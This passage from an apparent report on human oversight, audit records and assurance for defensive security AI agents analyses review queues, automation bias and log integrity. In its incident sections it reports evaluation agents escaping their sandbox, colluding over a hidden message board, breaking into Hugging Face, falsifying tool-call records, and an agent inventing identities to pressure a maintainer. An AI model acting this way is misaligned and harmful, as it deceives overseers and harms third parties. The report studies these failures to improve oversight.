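which fully occupies two analysts. Two are still too few, because escalations arrive unevenly and nobody can get back the minutes lost in a quiet spell. The queue would keep growing, so the centre needs a third analyst. If people had to approve all 600 actions, it would need more than 40.

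If the number of actions grows tenfold, so does the reviewing, which would then fully occupy 20 analysts. A team of 22 could keep the average wait to about a minute, because a large team needs proportionately less slack. The centre can avoid this growth only by escalating a smaller share of actions. To handle 6,000 actions an hour with the original three analysts, it would have to cut that share from 5% to 0.5%. If 1% of the actions deserve a person's attention, at least half of those will then go ahead without review.

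Waiting times climb steeply as reviewers approach full load. In the standard model of a queue with one reviewer, random arrivals and reviews of varying length, the average wait before a review begins is

*W* = *S* × ρ / (1 − ρ),

where *S* is the average length of a review and ρ the share of the time that the reviewer is busy. With four-minute reviews, the wait is 4 minutes at 50% load, 36 minutes at 90% and more than six hours at 99%. Three analysts who share a queue do better, but the pattern is the same.

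| Share of 600 actions escalated | Escalations per hour | Load on three analysts | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 30 | 67% | 1.8 minutes |
| 6% | 36 | 80% | 4.3 minutes |
| 7% | 42 | 93% | 18 minutes |
| 7.4% | 44.4 | 99% | 97 minutes |

From the first row to the last, escalations rise by about half and the wait becomes about 55 times as long. Real waits would probably be longer, because the model assumes that escalations arrive independently, whereas an attack tends to trigger many at once. Even at 7%, the average wait is more than twice the eight minutes that attackers take to start using stolen credentials, according to Elastic's figures. An attacker can also overload the queue deliberately. Adding 15 false escalations an hour to the usual 30 would use all the spare capacity, and the queue would never clear.

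Analysts under this pressure can always keep up by spending one minute on each case instead of four. The staffing figures then look adequate, but the review may no longer be worth much.

### The ironies of automation

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) described the problem in industrial plants and on flight decks. Designers automate a process because they think human operators are unreliable, then leave those operators to monitor the automation and take over when it fails. Vigilance studies had shown that when little happens on a display, even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on it for more than about half an hour. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people "can write down numbers without noticing what they are".

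Operators who seldom intervene also lose the skill to do so, and they lack an up-to-date picture of the process. Bainbridge mentions that manual operators came into the control room up to half an hour early to get a feel for what the plant was doing. An analyst woken at night to approve a mass revocation of credentials has to decide without that preparation.

If a computer decides faster than a person and takes more factors into account, nobody can check in real time that it is following its rules correctly. A person can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. Bainbridge thought that failures that unfold within seconds require a reliable automatic response. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the plant.

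The half-hour limit applies to people with too little to look at. For an analyst with ten escalations an hour, the greater danger is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation despite evidence against it. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists each read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Even long experience protected the readers only partly. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong, while inexperienced ones dropped from 79.7% to 19.8%. Hospitals should not expect the same numbers, because the suggestions were invented and wrong unusually often.

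*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examined 41 policies that rely on people to correct algorithms and concluded that most of the research contradicts them. People do override algorithms, but often in the wrong cases. London police who checked facial recognition matches judged them correct at three times the true rate. Explaining an algorithm's output is a common remedy, but it can make people trust the algorithm more even when the output is wrong.

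Green's second objection is that such policies cause harm by letting an agency adopt a flawed algorithm on the grounds that a person will catch its errors, and then blame that person when the algorithm fails. Green would require agencies to show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and to get public approval, before they use the algorithm.

Most of this evidence concerns people who weigh a single prediction, such as a defendant's risk of reoffending, and analysts who supervise agents might do better. But a security centre could easily apply Green's test to itself. Kang and colleagues would use drills to estimate the chance of a timely override. These drills could include proposals that are wrong in ways the analyst has to discover, because otherwise they measure only how fast people respond once they know an override is needed.

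### Experiments with security analysts

Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, tested a Microsoft product on 167 outside security analysts. Each analyst sorted 25 emails that employees had reported as suspicious. One group of 52 worked without AI, and another of 56 saw the agent's verdicts and reasons. The other 59 received the emails in the agent's order of priority but did not know that AI was involved. The agent had made no mistakes on the original emails, so Bono planted two errors in each queue, a malicious email marked harmless and a harmless one marked malicious.

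Analysts who saw the agent's verdicts missed 46% of the malicious emails it had called harmless, compared with 17% for analysts working without AI. When the agent called harmless emails malicious, analysts who saw its verdicts wrongly agreed 54% of the time. Analysts without AI misjudged 48% of the same emails, and the difference was not statistically significant. Bono, who works for Microsoft, concludes that analysts do not rubber-stamp "malicious" verdicts. That conclusion is fair, but both groups misjudged about half of these emails, so the analysts were a weak check on false alarms with or without the agent.

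The false reassurance is more worrying. The analysts had been told, accurately, that the agent's "harmless" verdicts were right 95% of the time, so it made sense to trust the agent. But as a result, they caught far fewer of its most dangerous mistakes.

People with less expertise show a similar weakness. Tariq, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Expertise Gaps*, gave 58 non-experts a language model to help them spot phishing emails or network intrusions. With its help, they raised fewer false alarms about phishing and missed fewer intrusions. But they accepted confident answers more readily whether or not the answers were right, so the model's confident mistakes made their own errors worse. Each participant judged only four to six cases, too few to say much about the size of the effect.

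A working security operations centre offers more realistic study conditions but no control group. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes 14 months in a university's centre, where the researchers built an AI companion that investigates alerts and drafts reports. It can only read data, and analysts decide how to close each case. Analysts reused its output in more than 90% of the closing reports for cases on which they had consulted it, and the heaviest users saved an estimated 30 to 50% of their time.

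A reuse rate of 90% could reflect either careful checking of a good tool or blind trust. Banstola and colleagues attribute it to a format that makes checking easy, since the companion presents the same evidence, including screenshots, that an analyst would have gathered by hand. But better presentation does not always improve review. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people who used an interface that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions found errors faster and felt more confident, but were no more accurate.

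Most of the 25 practitioners interviewed for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) rejected language models for core decisions such as detecting attacks and analysing incidents, and over-reliance was a central concern. Researchers who build defensive agents have been cautious too. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) found that only 5 of 35 defensive systems (14.3%) ran from start to finish with little or no human approval, compared with 39 of 47 offensive ones (83%). It attributes the gap mainly to how much risk each side can accept, since quarantining a machine can disrupt a working business. The count covers research systems and may not match what companies use. But if most defensive designs rely on a person's approval, their safety depends heavily on how well that person judges what to approve.

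### What people approve in practice

Coding agents provide far more data because millions of people use them. Anthropic's Claude Code has traditionally asked users for permission before it runs a command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports that users accepted 93% of these requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97% by August.

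A high approval rate alone doesn't show whether reviewers are careful, because if 97% of requests are safe, a perfect reviewer will approve 97%. Anthropic therefore commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers that replaced one request in each session with a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Three analysts sharing 30 escalations an hour equally would each reach 50 in five hours, well within a shift.

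An automatic classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers caught only six that it missed, so the two together would have blocked 943. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose. Anthropic published the results to support making the classifier the default. Analysts on a live network would probably take more care, but they would have to do much better than the testers to match the classifier.

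How an agent asks for approval may also matter. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code submits for approval, compared with 3% of its individual requests. A plan shows what the agent is trying to achieve, which a person can judge more easily than an isolated command. Some rejections surely reflect taste rather than safety concerns, so the figures do not show that people spot dangerous plans.

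People overseeing agents do notice obvious failures. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people oversee a coding agent that sometimes produced correct code, sometimes a hidden defect and sometimes a defect that made the checks fail. Participants readily noticed the visible failures but often missed the hidden defects while feeling highly confident. Defensive agents can make both kinds of mistake. If an agent wrongly isolates a customer service, customers complain within minutes, but if it wrongly dismisses an alert, the mistake stays hidden until the intruder does something conspicuous.

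Experienced users tend to stop approving each step. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which analysed millions of interactions, found that new users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Yet experienced users interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic takes this as a sign of active monitoring and argues against rules that require approval of every action. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they set harder tasks, on which the agent goes wrong more often.

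The most common reason for interrupting, in 32% of cases, was to correct the agent or supply technical context it lacked. The agent in the migration case needed this kind of help. But programmers can usually test the agent's work and undo it before anyone else depends on it. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the actions in Anthropic's wider sample, and only 0.8% of all actions in that sample appeared irreversible. A supervisor on a live network is less able to let an agent make a mistake and correct it afterward.

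### Overseeing policies, samples and exceptions

If people cannot usefully approve every action, they could instead set the agent's policies, check random samples of its work and decide only the exceptional cases. Most actions would then no longer wait for approval. This approach also fits Kott's proposal that supervisors revise an agent's goals and constraints at their own pace. But the agent or a filter must identify the exceptional cases, and people may never see any it misses.

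Microsoft's phishing agent closes the emails it considers harmless and leaves the rest to analysts. With this arrangement, analysts in Bono's trial found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as those without AI. Bono sees little point in showing analysts the emails the agent considers harmless, since they mostly agree with it anyway. Yet analysts who were shown malicious emails that the agent had wrongly judged harmless still caught 54% of them, which they could not have done if the agent had closed those emails without review.

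Suppose staff report 1,000 emails, of which 120 are malicious. The agent finds 80% of the malicious emails, and 80% of its alarms are correct, which is the accuracy Bono built into the trial. It closes the other 880 emails without an analyst seeing them, and 24 of those are malicious. Analysts who checked all 880 might catch 13. A bank might think that worth the effort, while a small firm might prefer to spend the hours on something else.

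Claude Code's classifier is a similar filter for actions. In March, Anthropic tested it on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. It let through 17%, though with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. It wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, it stops the agent and calls a person. This catches an agent that keeps attempting actions the classifier blocks, but not one that takes a single harmful action the classifier allows.

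The agent can also ask for help. Anthropic found that Claude Code asked clarifying questions more than twice as often on the hardest tasks as on the simplest, so it seems to have some sense of its own uncertainty. Asking for help would not have prevented the problem in the migration case, where the agent had no reason to doubt what it saw.

Random sampling can catch harmful actions that no one recognised as exceptions. Of the 600 actions an hour in the earlier example, 570 go ahead without escalation. If analysts check 2% of these at four minutes each, they review about 274 a day, which takes about 18 hours of work. Suppose one action in 1,000 is harmful and the analysts recognise every harmful one they see. A day's sample then has a 1 − 0.999^274, or about 24%, chance of including at least one, and a week's samples have about an 85% chance. Sampling can therefore reveal a recurring fault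 fairly soon, but it has a 98% chance of missing any particular harmful action, however serious, and it finds the others only after they have happened.

High-impact actions therefore still need a human decision beforehand. Anthropic showed that people review routine commands poorly, but it still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. If an agent proposes a mass revocation twice a year, the people who decide will be out of practice and will have to act quickly on little information. This is the problem Bainbridge described, rather than approval fatigue or a long queue. Bainbridge recommended frequent practice on a realistic simulator, and thought that the most successful automated systems might need the greatest investment in training because their operators rarely have to intervene.

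## Audit records: reconstructing what an agent did and why

When staff decide only the exceptional cases and check a small sample of the rest, most of an agent's actions take effect before anyone has looked at them. If one causes harm, an auditor has to work out what happened from the records left by the agent and the systems around it. Kang and colleagues make logs that reveal tampering a condition of their safe harbor, but an auditor needs much more than that.

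### What an auditor must establish

Suppose an agent mistakenly isolates a critical server during an approved migration, and an auditor investigates a month later. The auditor must answer six questions, and no single log contains all the answers.

| Question | Records needed | In the migration case |
|---|---|---|
| Which agent acted? | A separate identity for each running agent, and a log of the credentials it used | The agent that handles server alerts, or another with the same access |
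| On whose authority? | The authority envelope in force, who approved it, and any approval or delegation | The manager who allowed automatic isolation |
| On what information? | Everything the agent read, with sources and times | The burst of renaming, but no calendar of planned changes |
| With which versions? | Identifiers for the model, its instructions and settings, its tools and the policy | The versions running that night, even if the centre has since updated them |
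| With what effect? | Records from the affected systems, before and after | How long customers lost service and what the rollback restored |
| Was it permitted? | The monitor's decision, the facts it used and the text of the policy | Whether the rules mentioned migrations |

The record of an action's effect has to come from the affected system, because an agent's report that it isolated a server doesn't prove that it did. The centre also has to keep old policies so that an auditor can check last month's action against the rules in force at the time.

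In most organisations these records sit in different products. *The PBSAI Governance Ecosystem* (Willis, 2026) describes evidence scattered across dashboards, response logs and tickets, and proposes a layer of small agents above the existing security tools to bring it together. Every call to one of these agents carries a "context envelope" (unrelated to an authority envelope), a structured header that lists the task, relevant policies, constraints, basis for the decision and origin of the data. The agent applies fixed rules first and calls a language model only when it needs to exercise judgement or interpret language. It then signs its output, which must follow a set format. The outputs form an evidence graph, so an auditor could follow the links from the isolated server back to the alert, agent, model and policy.

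In the migration case, the graph would show that the calendar was not among the agent's sources, which would lead investigators directly to the fault. But Willis proposes a design and leaves measurement to later work. The field that records the basis for a decision holds whatever reason the agent gives, which may not be the real one. The graph also covers only activity that passes through the envelope, so it would miss anything an agent did through another route to the network.

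### How a hash chain reveals tampering

A hash function turns a text of any length into a short number, its hash. With a good one, such as SHA-256, changing a single character produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same one. In a chained log, the hash of each entry *e*<sub>*i*</sub> also depends on the hash before it:

*h*<sub>*i*</sub> = *H*(*h*<sub>*i*−1</sub>, *e*<sub>*i*</sub>).

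A toy version can be worked out by hand. Each entry has a three-digit code, and the hash starts at 0. To get each new hash, we multiply the previous hash by 37, add the entry's code, and keep the last three digits.

| Entry | Code | Hash | Hash if someone changes policy 5 to policy 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent asks to isolate server 14 | 114 | 114 | 114 |
| Monitor allows it under policy 5 | 205 | 423 | 424 |
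| Server 14 goes offline | 314 | 965 | 002 |

The procedure has three steps.

1. The logging software computes a hash for each entry as it arrives.
2. At regular intervals it sends the latest hash, here 965, to someone outside the organisation.
3. An auditor later recomputes the chain from the entries and compares the result with the deposited hash.

If an administrator changes the policy number to hide a mistake, the recomputed chain ends in 002 and the auditor knows that somebody altered the log. If the administrator deletes the second entry, the chain ends in 532. In this toy example, a forger could easily adjust another entry to restore the original final number. Real hashes are far longer and give a forger no easy way to do this.

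The outside deposit is essential because an administrator who controls the whole log could otherwise change the entry, recompute every later hash and hand over a consistent chain ending in 002. Entries written since the last deposit can still be altered, so with hourly deposits an intruder could rewrite up to an hour of entries. Digital signatures can give similar protection, but only while the signing key stays secret.

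A matching hash proves only that the auditor has the same entries the organisation had when it made the deposit. The entries may still be false or omit some of the agent's actions, and the reasons they give may not be why the agent acted. For example, if the software records "server 14" when the agent has isolated server 15, the hash will still match.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The largest test of agent records so far came in July 2026, during an OpenAI evaluation of how well its models could exploit software flaws. The agents were supposed to work separately and offline, but they found a way to exchange messages through a shared internal service, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's production systems to look for help with the evaluation.

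OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and its technical report show how often staff came close to noticing the problem. In late May, an internal team saw an agent use an improvised message board and reach the internet without permission. On 27 June, an alert led responders to the right evaluation and its message board, but OpenAI acknowledges that on-call staff advised them that they did not need to stop the run. An outage led to a security incident on 5 July, and OpenAI rebuilt the shared service and resumed testing two days later. By 8 July the agents were online again with a new message board, and on 11 July they entered Hugging Face's systems. An alert finally exposed them on 19 July. OpenAI connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day, about eight weeks after its staff first saw the behaviour.

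OpenAI had records of much of this at the time, but it had no one who both knew what the May observation meant and was responsible for responding in July. An organization can keep good records and still detect a problem very late, and late detection may not help at all when an agent can revoke credentials in seconds. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, said after the summer's incidents that relying on detection after the fact "will not be enough".

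Hugging Face responded faster, cutting off the agents on 13 July. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), staff used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events and reconstructed the timeline in hours instead of days. They first tried commercial models, but the safeguards could not tell an investigator from an attacker and blocked the work, so the staff switched to an open model on their own machines. In *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, Schneier (2026) quotes a later count of about 17,600 actions, recovered from the agent's logs on a sandbox it had used.

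Hugging Face could therefore describe much of what the intruder did and which credentials it touched, but on 16 July it still did not know which model was behind the attack. The answer came from comparing its records with OpenAI's. OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored with an outside service, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them. The name of an OpenAI server also appeared in Hugging Face's evidence. If the agents' owner had not come forward, the first question in the auditor's table might have gone unanswered.

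### Measuring completeness

Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, then spent six days at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on about 1,300 agent transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the main message board. It also contains a rare attempt to measure how much of the activity the records captured.

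Let *A* be the set of actions the agents took and *R* the set of actions on record. Completeness is

*C* = |*A* ∩ *R*| / |*A*|.

Nobody has a full list of *A*, so METR used one record to test another. It picked 100 messages at random from the board and searched the transcripts for the action that had written each one. From this it estimated that the transcripts contained a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. A sample of 100 leaves some uncertainty. If METR had found 91 of the messages, for instance, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 84% to 95%.

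An explanation often depends on several actions in sequence, so a record that captures about 90% of actions can still leave many explanations incomplete. If each action has a 91% chance of being recorded, independently of the others, the chance of having all the actions in a sequence of five is 0.91^5, or 62%. For a sequence of ten, it is 39%. The gaps at OpenAI were probably not independent, since many arose when an agent's working environment reset and a stretch of its history disappeared. An investigator may therefore have a complete record of one episode and no record of another. The method also measures only activity that left a message on the board, and the agents sometimes communicated elsewhere.

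METR found that agents had deliberately falsified the record of some tool calls in about 7% of the transcripts. Every case it found was a small and obvious test, but it could not rule out subtler ones. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with METR's finding, because OpenAI supplied the transcripts that contain the falsified outputs. The monitors may use a different record, but neither organization explains the discrepancy.

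A hash chain would not have detected these entries because they were false when the software wrote them. It is safer to take the record from the system that carries out the action, or from a checkpoint at the edge of the agent's virtual machine, like the one in KAIROS. Even these records are not fully reliable, since some of OpenAI's agents gained control of the machines around them.

The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions, so METR estimated them and checked its method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. An estimate may not be enough to settle a dispute over whether an agent acted before or after receiving an order.

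### Agents that give work to other agents

When one agent hands a task to another, knowing which agent acted no longer settles who authorised the action. The log has to link each agent to the one that gave it the task, and so on back to a person. Each agent's authority envelope should also lie within the envelope of the agent above it:

*E*<sub>0</sub> ⊇ *E*<sub>1</sub> ⊇ … ⊇ *E*<sub>*n*</sub>.

Suppose an analyst lets a coordinating agent isolate any office laptop, and the coordinator tells a helper to deal with the third floor. The helper then isolates a laptop on the fourth floor, which the coordinator had permission to do but the helper did not. An auditor can quickly find the fault if each has its own identity, but if they share a credential, the log shows only a permitted action.

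OpenAI's agents shared a credential for the internal service they misused. OpenAI had provided it so they could install software packages, and removed it from new workloads in July. METR had to identify the agents by tracing messages, and concluded that roughly 1,200 had used the board and 700 had joined the attack. One agent sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Nine of the 30 agents METR sampled had at some point received work that traced back to that agent.

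No person had given that agent authority over the others, but METR notes that they may have treated its messages as instructions anyway. OpenAI describes an agent that hesitated to run unauthorised code until another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. An auditor of a team of agents therefore needs to know both who asked for an action and who had the right to order it. PBSAI's envelope has fields for the task and the policy behind it, which would help with official handovers but do little for a conversation on a channel the designers didn't know about.

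### Why a replay may not repeat the run

An auditor can rerun a playbook on the same input and get the same output, but an agent may act differently the second time. Language models usually generate text partly at random. Even with that randomness turned off, hardware that adds the same numbers in a different order can round them differently, which sometimes changes the output when two words are almost equally likely. The websites, servers and other agents involved in the first run have also changed since then. If each step has a 99% chance of coming out the same, a run of 200 steps has only a 13% chance of repeating in full, and one different step early on can alter everything after it.

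The model may also be unavailable to investigators. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the internal model that did most of the damage, so METR could not question it or run it again. This was a reasonable way to contain a dangerous model, but it removed one of the best ways to find out why the agents behaved as they did. Keeping a sealed copy for investigators to run in isolation would avoid this problem.

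If the centre has stored the model's outputs and the tools' results, an auditor can replay them through the monitor, and a monitor made of ordinary software will reach the same decisions. This lets the auditor check whether the policy permitted an action. The auditor can also run the model afresh many times to estimate how often it tends to take such actions and what makes them more or less likely.

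An incident at AISI raised a question that the original transcripts were not enough to answer. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents in 10 of 122 runs of a hacking test in July took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to pressure the maintainer, who refused. This activity began on 25 July, and general security monitoring detected unusual outgoing data on 28 July. Staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert. AISI had no monitor on the test itself, though one might have caught the agent days earlier.

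With the transcripts, AISI could list the actions, attribute them to particular runs and contact the people affected. It could not tell whether the agent had treated its targets as real or as part of the exercise, and called the evidence mixed. Rerunning the scenario with a clear statement that the targets were real might show whether the model then held back, but it would not show what the agent had believed in July. In September AISI measured a tendency of this kind in simulations, and found that GPT-6 Astra was more likely than earlier OpenAI models to make unsanctioned attacks through software that others rely on. AISI's October follow-up, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, examines why Mythos 5 pursued the attack, and Anthropic planned its own assessment of the transcripts.

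Reruns can also test whether a missing safeguard would have helped. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when the models ran with the instructions and software of its commercial products. It also says its current monitoring of agents' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI had used what it learned from the investigation to make its monitors better at detecting this kind of behaviour.

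### Records of actions and records of reasoning

Hugging Face and METR reached different conclusions about the purpose of the Hugging Face attack. Hugging Face worked from a log of actions and believed that the agents wanted to steal the test solutions, according to the passage Schneier quotes. METR could read the agents' reasoning and concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked. Many had already decided that their tasks were impossible, and they had a way to produce the required answers but expected the scorer to reject them. The difference matters for prevention because locking away the solutions would remove only the first motive.

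An agent's recorded reasoning does not settle every dispute about why it acted. OpenAI had the same transcripts and still calls the search for solutions a primary driver of the attacks. It agrees, however, that once agents had the answer, they kept attacking because of what they thought the scorer would check.

A model's written reasoning also may not reflect what produced its answer. Turpin and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023) by giving models sample questions whose correct answer was always option A. The models often wrongly chose A on a new question and gave plausible justifications that almost never mentioned the pattern. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic ran a similar test on models trained to reason at length, adding hints to multiple-choice questions. When a hint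 changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%.

An admission in the reasoning is thus much better evidence than silence. Suppose an auditor thinks it equally likely that a planted instruction did or did not cause an agent's decision, and that the agent would mention the instruction a quarter of the time if it was the cause. If the reasoning doesn't mention the instruction, the probability that it was the cause falls only from 50% to 43%.

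These were short questions, on which a model can use a hint without writing anything about it. Long tasks may require models to write out more of their reasoning. OpenAI's agents discussed their attempts at deception freely, and METR saw them try to alter the record of their actions but not their written reasoning. That reasoning was probably the most useful evidence about the incident. Such records would be less useful if models became able to solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning.

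An agent's final report is a third kind of record, and the weakest. In tests published in April 2026, AISI found Claude Mythos Preview significantly more likely than an earlier model to give outputs that were misleading when compared with its own reasoning. A later model, Opus 4.7, did not appear to do this. A security centre that keeps only the agent's summary of each incident could not detect such a discrepancy.

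Auditors also need the exact instructions the agent received, because these can be wrong. In separate incidents at Anthropic, staff told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the open internet. Without a record of that message, an investigator might conclude that the agent was reckless towards real systems, when it had some reason to think its actions were harmless.

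### Who reads the records, and on what terms

Most of the 1,300 transcripts from OpenAI were extremely long, often millions of tokens each, far more than three people could read in six days. METR had agents running GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, which cost about $400,000 in computing credits and produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. One agent overlooked a large part of the data for a chart, and METR took some time to notice. Another described a plainly deceptive act without making clear that it was deceptive. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models involved in the attack, and METR could not rule out that it had misled them on purpose. According to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, METR's chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, told reporters that the main problem was a simpler one, that the analysis "was very credulous" about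 the agents' own account of events.

AISI reviewed its 122 runs using both automated scanning and expert reading. It then scanned about 40,000 older transcripts, containing close to four million messages, for similar behaviour, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. The reliability of such a large search depends on how many cases the scanner misses. An auditor can estimate this by planting known examples among the transcripts, much as Bono planted errors in the analysts' queues. The scanner should preferably be built on a different model from the one under investigation.

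The other constraint is access. Auditability requires that an independent party can do the checking, and METR was only partly independent at OpenAI. OpenAI fixed the period, agreed a list of seven questions, supplied the data and could remove non-public information from the published text. METR took no payment and says that, except where it notes otherwise, the redactions left out nothing important to its conclusions. It also says it was aware that it might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some of its wording. War on the Rocks objects that outside scrutiny began only after OpenAI had detected and framed the incident. In the United States, reporting such incidents is still voluntary for companies.

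The agreement did not cover several large questions, including how the behaviour arose in training, whether the safeguards were adequate and what the agents did inside OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. OpenAI's reports address all three, but METR did not check them. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside investigators to be able to run the models involved and examine their training data. Anthropic has since offered METR better terms for its own incidents, including an initial eight weeks, transcripts from beyond the period of the incidents, and staff who may share confidential information.

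An organisation whose defensive agent takes down a hospital's network would be in much the same position as OpenAI. It would hold the logs, decide when the incident began and have an interest in the answer. It could reduce this conflict of interest beforehand by depositing its hashes with an outsider, keeping retired model and policy versions, and agreeing in writing to let the auditor choose which weeks to examine.

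## Assurance: whether evidence of safety keeps up with autonomy

An owner deciding whether to let an agent isolate live servers needs evidence of how often it will make mistakes, beyond records that let an auditor explain past ones. Critics who doubt that control and adaptation can be reconciled expect this evidence to fall behind as agents gain autonomy. An agent with more autonomy meets more kinds of situations, carries out longer sequences of actions and can do worse damage, so its owner needs more evidence. Existing evidence also becomes less relevant whenever the agent, its surroundings or its opponents change.

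### How many clean trials a claim needs

Suppose an agent makes a harmful mistake with probability *p* each time it handles an incident, and that the trials are independent and representative of real use. The probability of *n* trials without a mistake is (1 − *p*)^*n*. If some value of *p* makes this less than 5%, a clean record would be surprising, and the owner can reject that value with 95% confidence. Setting (1 − *p*)^*n* equal to 0.05 gives an upper bound of

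*p* ≈ 3/*n*,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A bound of 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 clean trials, or about 47,000 if one trial goes wrong. With some invented but plausible figures for a security operations centre, the waiting times look like this:

| Action | Tolerable rate of mistakes | Clean trials needed | Time to collect them from real incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
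| Quarantine an office laptop | 1 in 100 | 300 | 15 days at 20 a day |
| Isolate a live server | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4 years at 2 a day |
| Revoke every credential | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 15,000 years at 2 a year |

Long tasks make matters worse because small error rates compound. If an agent gets each step right 99.9% of the time and its errors are independent, it will complete a 500-step task without an error about 61% of the time (0.999^500). To complete 99% of such tasks without an error, it would have to get about 99.998% of steps right. Self-correction improves these odds. With 99.9% accuracy per step, an agent that notices and corrects nine in ten of its errors would finish about 95% of tasks with no uncorrected errors. Errors may also cluster, since one misreading of a log can lead to several bad decisions. Fewer tasks would then go wrong, but the failures would be more serious.

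The critics' argument fits in a rough formula. Let *m* be the number of kinds of situation that need separate evidence, *k* the number of steps in a task, *r* the tolerable rate of failed tasks, and *f* the share of existing test results that still apply. The number of steps the owner has to test is about

3*mk* / (*rf*).

For an agent that advises on 4 kinds of incident in 20 steps, with a tolerable failure rate of 1 in 100 and no outdated results, the formula gives 24,000 steps. If the agent instead acts alone on 12 kinds of incident in 200 steps, with a tolerable rate of 1 in 10,000 and half the old results no longer applicable, the total is 144 million, 6,000 times as many. The formula is strict because it assumes that success in one kind of situation is no evidence of success in another. Most replies to the critics amount to changing one of its terms.

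### Testing for very rare failures

Engineers ran into this problem with aircraft computers decades ago. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one in a billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Testers running one copy would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see a failure, and with 10,000 copies they would wait 114 years. Fixing bugs during testing doesn't make the method practical. Butler and Finelli extrapolated the trend from a program with six bugs already removed and found that it would need 23 removals to become reliable enough, and that the last bug would take about 340,000 years to find.

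Butler and Finelli did identify an exception for systems that make few decisions, each of which can be tested quickly. A system that receives one input a month, at a tenth of a second per test, would need only 16 days of testing. They set this case aside because flight controls handle many inputs a second, but the decision to revoke every credential comes up very rarely. With 100 simulated networks and an hour per trial, a centre could run its 30,000 trials in under two weeks. It would then have to show that the simulations resemble its own network during a real attack, which no number of simulated trials can establish.

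Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what an observer with no prior knowledge should expect after a system has run for a time *t*₀ without failing. The probability that it runs for a further time *t* without failing is

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*).

An agent that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has a 91% chance of running another 100 without one, a 50% chance of another 1,000 and a 10% chance of another 9,000. Past success supports a forecast about as long as the record, so it gives little assurance to an owner who wants to rule out a once-in-a-century disaster.

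Littlewood and Strigini also showed how debugging improves reliability more and more slowly. Between the 40th and the 130th failure of a command and control system, total testing time rose almost twelvefold, while the estimated time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. Testing tends to expose the faults that cause frequent failures first, so each remaining fault is harder to find and removing it improves reliability less. They concluded that even if engineers achieved extremely high reliability, nobody would know until the product had been in use for a very long time.

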